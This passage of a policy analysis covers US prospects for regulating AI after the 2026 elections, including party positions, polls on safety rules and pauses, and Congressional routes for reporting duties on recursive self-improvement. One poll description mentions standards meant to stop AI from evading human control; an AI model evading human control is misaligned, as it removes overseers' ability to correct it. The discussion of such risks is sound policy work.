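The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll is weak evidence that voters want rules on AI research, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for reasons such as electricity prices. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

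### Where the main actors stand

OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal requirements. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement. According to IFP, Sam Altman, Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive of Google DeepMind, have also said they would support managing the pace of AI development. A rule that binds every company would let each slow down without falling behind its rivals. It could also protect the companies from stricter rules, since OpenAI's plan would override state laws.

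The White House prefers voluntary agreements, though its position is less fixed than its speeches suggest. Trump has said he favours kill switches, but he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Bernie Sanders told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day" and may still be persuadable on AI safety (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

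Republicans in Congress disagree about regulating AI. Mike Johnson, the outgoing Speaker of the House, said that Congress was less qualified to write rules for AI than the companies building it. Senator Ted Cruz, who has also resisted regulation, called the warnings "scary stuff" and hopes for a bipartisan bill on catastrophic risk. Pat Harrigan supports Whitesides's bill because participation would remain voluntary.

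Democrats and their allies are divided mainly between bans and supervision. Sanders, Casar, Khanna and Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, want to ban self-improving systems at least temporarily. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington would require developers to report safety incidents, including "unsafe" recursive self-improvement (RSI). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants to clarify that companies are liable for risks from internal development, even of models they never plan to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Such liability would cover automated research without requiring a definition of it, but only after the research had caused harm that a court could attribute to it.

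Policy groups are just as divided. ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want prohibition, while IFP recommends preparation. In IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not sure the benefits of slowing AI down would exceed the drawbacks. They also worry that a public backlash could lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) presents Congress with a choice between two possible coalitions: progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who would constrain AI development, or more pragmatic members of both parties who would promote its adoption. But a duty to report how much research is automated doesn't fit neatly into either path, and members of both coalitions could vote for it.

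### What polls have asked

Many polls show strong support for regulating AI. Two of the most detailed are the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first used online panels and had a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an Associated Press-NORC survey, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers a Politico survey. Gallup asked about the trade-off between safety rules and speed.

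| Poll | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| The same | The same | The same ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development to reduce risks, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue |
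| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Supporting or opposing independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Gallup | US adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or the fastest development with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Associated Press-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

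None of these questions mentions AI systems that do AI research. The closest is another AI Policy Institute question, in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. A person could agree with that without having a view on whether AI agents should design experiments.

Support for a ban depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a temporary ban got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill could cite the first number and opponents the second. The survey also described the standards as a way to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control, which made that option attractive. Quinnipiac and Gallup asked different questions and found similar majorities for safety rules, so the general preference for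 such rules is probably real.

The public held this preference before policy groups took up the subject. In a September 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans, reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Public hostility to regulation therefore can't explain why groups neglected automated research, but the low priority voters give AI might. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

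### Prospects in the new Congress

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those four votes.

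A veto is much harder to overcome. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favour, it would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's total, and about 31 of its 173 representatives. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode only one of his vetoes, on the annual defence bill. Wiblin sees hints that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches could attract enough votes to override a veto, but he does not think restrictions strong enough to slow the companies down could now.

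The FRONTIER Act is probably the bill to watch. Its first version combined safety audits and incident reports with emergency powers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and to override only those state laws that are weaker. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. A draft the two published in June would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models. The new version would give the government more information about automated research, but Trahan may lose the Republican votes she would need to override a veto.

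Some members of Congress want a new committee to write the legislation. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a temporary committee with members from both chambers, arguing that the potential threat from automated AI research is serious and urgent. Van Hollen also favours a joint committee, while Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate-only select committee. A single committee could consider security, competition and computing power together, and Congress can create a joint one without the president's signature.

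Existing committees would lose influence, though. Cruz said that taking the issue away from them "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, and some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a select panel in their chamber. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a joint committee. A special committee also might not reach an agreement. The one Congress created in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit failed to agree on a bill, even though Congress had promised the bill a quick vote.

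Even under a veto threat, Congress could attach a modest reporting duty, or money for the federal AI centre, to a bill the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill. Members are already trying to add limits on chip exports to that bill. Committees can also question company staff under oath. Wiblin suggests asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which models they are training and with how much computing power, and asking Anthropic for its evidence that further self-improvement is safe. The answers could give legislators a baseline, but a hearing would not produce the regular, comparable figures that a reporting law would.

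The president can't veto state laws, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships, so a California law on reporting seems more likely in 2027 than a federal one. A federal reporting duty is plausible before the 2028 election if Trump accepts it as part of a larger deal. A federal licence or ban is unlikely before then unless he changes his mind or another incident changes many Republicans' votes.

Wiblin expects that an incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in could make legislators ten or a hundred times as willing to act, and he urges people to draft good laws now. IFP, which is far more sceptical than Wiblin of slowing AI down, also wants careful preparation so that Congress does not respond haphazardly. The shortage of licensing designs would matter a great deal if such an incident came soon. Wiblin guesses that the slogan would then be "ban superintelligence", which would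 not by itself cover automated research.
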